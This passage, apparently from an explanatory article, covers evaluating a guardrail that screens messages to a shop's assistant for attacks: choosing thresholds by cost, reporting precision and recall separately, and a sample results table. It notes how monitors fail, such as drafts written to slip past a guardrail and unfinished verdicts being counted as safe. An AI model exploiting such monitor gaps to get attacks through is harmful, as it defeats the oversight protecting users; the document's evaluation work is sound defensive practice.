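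The numbers of missed attacks are the least reliable figures in this table. Logs give a good estimate of f(t), but the shop has to estimate how recall changes with the threshold mostly from constructed attacks. It should repeat the calculation with higher and lower miss rates and check whether the same threshold is still the best.

The costs also need to be combined with a realistic prevalence of attacks. Lan and colleagues give illustrative costs of 1 for a false positive, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for sending a message to a reviewer, which in their test is another language model. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each detector had to send over 91.8% of messages to the reviewer, at an average cost of 1.35 to 1.39 per message. Blocking every message would have cost 0.12 per message, because only 12% of the messages were legitimate. With the same costs in the shop's traffic, blocking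 everything would cost about 1.00 per message, letting everything through 0.12 and using the middle threshold 0.02.

Choosing a threshold only to limit missed attacks can produce many false positives. With the threshold that Lan and colleagues chose, the reviewer missed no attacks in the calibration data, but it flagged 98.6% of the legitimate messages.

### What to report

Grynets and colleagues argue for reporting precision and recall separately because the two errors have different consequences. In their system, a false block wastes a reviewer's time, while a miss lets a real violation through. On 29 drafts, their guardrail had a precision of 0.733, a recall of 0.688 and a false-positive rate of 0.308, which corresponds to catching 11 of 16 violations and blocking 4 of 13 acceptable drafts. Its F1 was 0.710, and flagging all 29 drafts would have scored 0.711. Readers therefore need the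 separate figures to tell this guardrail from one that blocks everything.

They also warn that their figures don't predict error rates in live traffic, because they wrote many of the drafts to get past the guardrail. The shop's synthetic attacks need the same warning. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, found that reporting class counts and the origin of the data alongside error rates would often be enough to make a comparison interpretable.

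The shop's report could look like this:

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Composition, logs | 5,000 unflagged, 500 flagged and 1,000 hard benign messages | |
| Composition, attacks | 1,000 public attacks in 50 families; 1,000 synthetic attacks from 100 scenarios | |
| Prevalence in live traffic | 0.12% | 0.10–0.21% |
| Precision in live traffic | 20% | 17–24% |
| Recall, live traffic | 83% | 47–99% |
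| Recall, public attacks | 90% | 84–96% |
| Recall, synthetic attacks | 60% | 54–66% |
| FPR, live traffic | 0.40% | 0.38–0.42% |
| FPR, hard benign messages | 15% | 13–17% |
| FPR, harmless rewrites (control) | 0.6% | 0.3–1.3% |
| Parsing errors, constructed attacks | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | about 1–3% |
| Parsing errors, legitimate unflagged messages | 5 of 4,999 (0.1%) | 0.04–0.23% |
| Unreadable verdicts | Forwarded to the assistant and counted as "safe" | |
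| Threshold | 0.62, chosen on the previous month's data; one miss equals 50 blocks | |
| Versions | Guardrail 2.3, scoring harness 1.8, labelling policy 4 | |

The intervals for live prevalence and recall treat the 1,000 caught attacks as exact. Those for recall on constructed attacks allow for related messages.

Parsing errors should have separate rows for attacks and benign messages, because the rates can differ widely. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), one guardrail ran out of tokens on 39% of attacks but only 3% of benign messages. Unfinished answers counted as benign, so it caught 55% of attacks. Version numbers matter too, because a different harness or an updated model can change the results, as HiveTraceLab and Shire and Kim found.

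The shop can't publish its customers' messages, but it could publish a file with a row for each message, listing the part of the test set it belongs to, its family or conversation, and its weight, label, score and verdict. Other people could then recalculate every metric, try different costs or prevalences, and calculate their own intervals. If the shop kept the messages and used the same row numbers for the next guardrail, it could also run a paired comparison without relabelling them.
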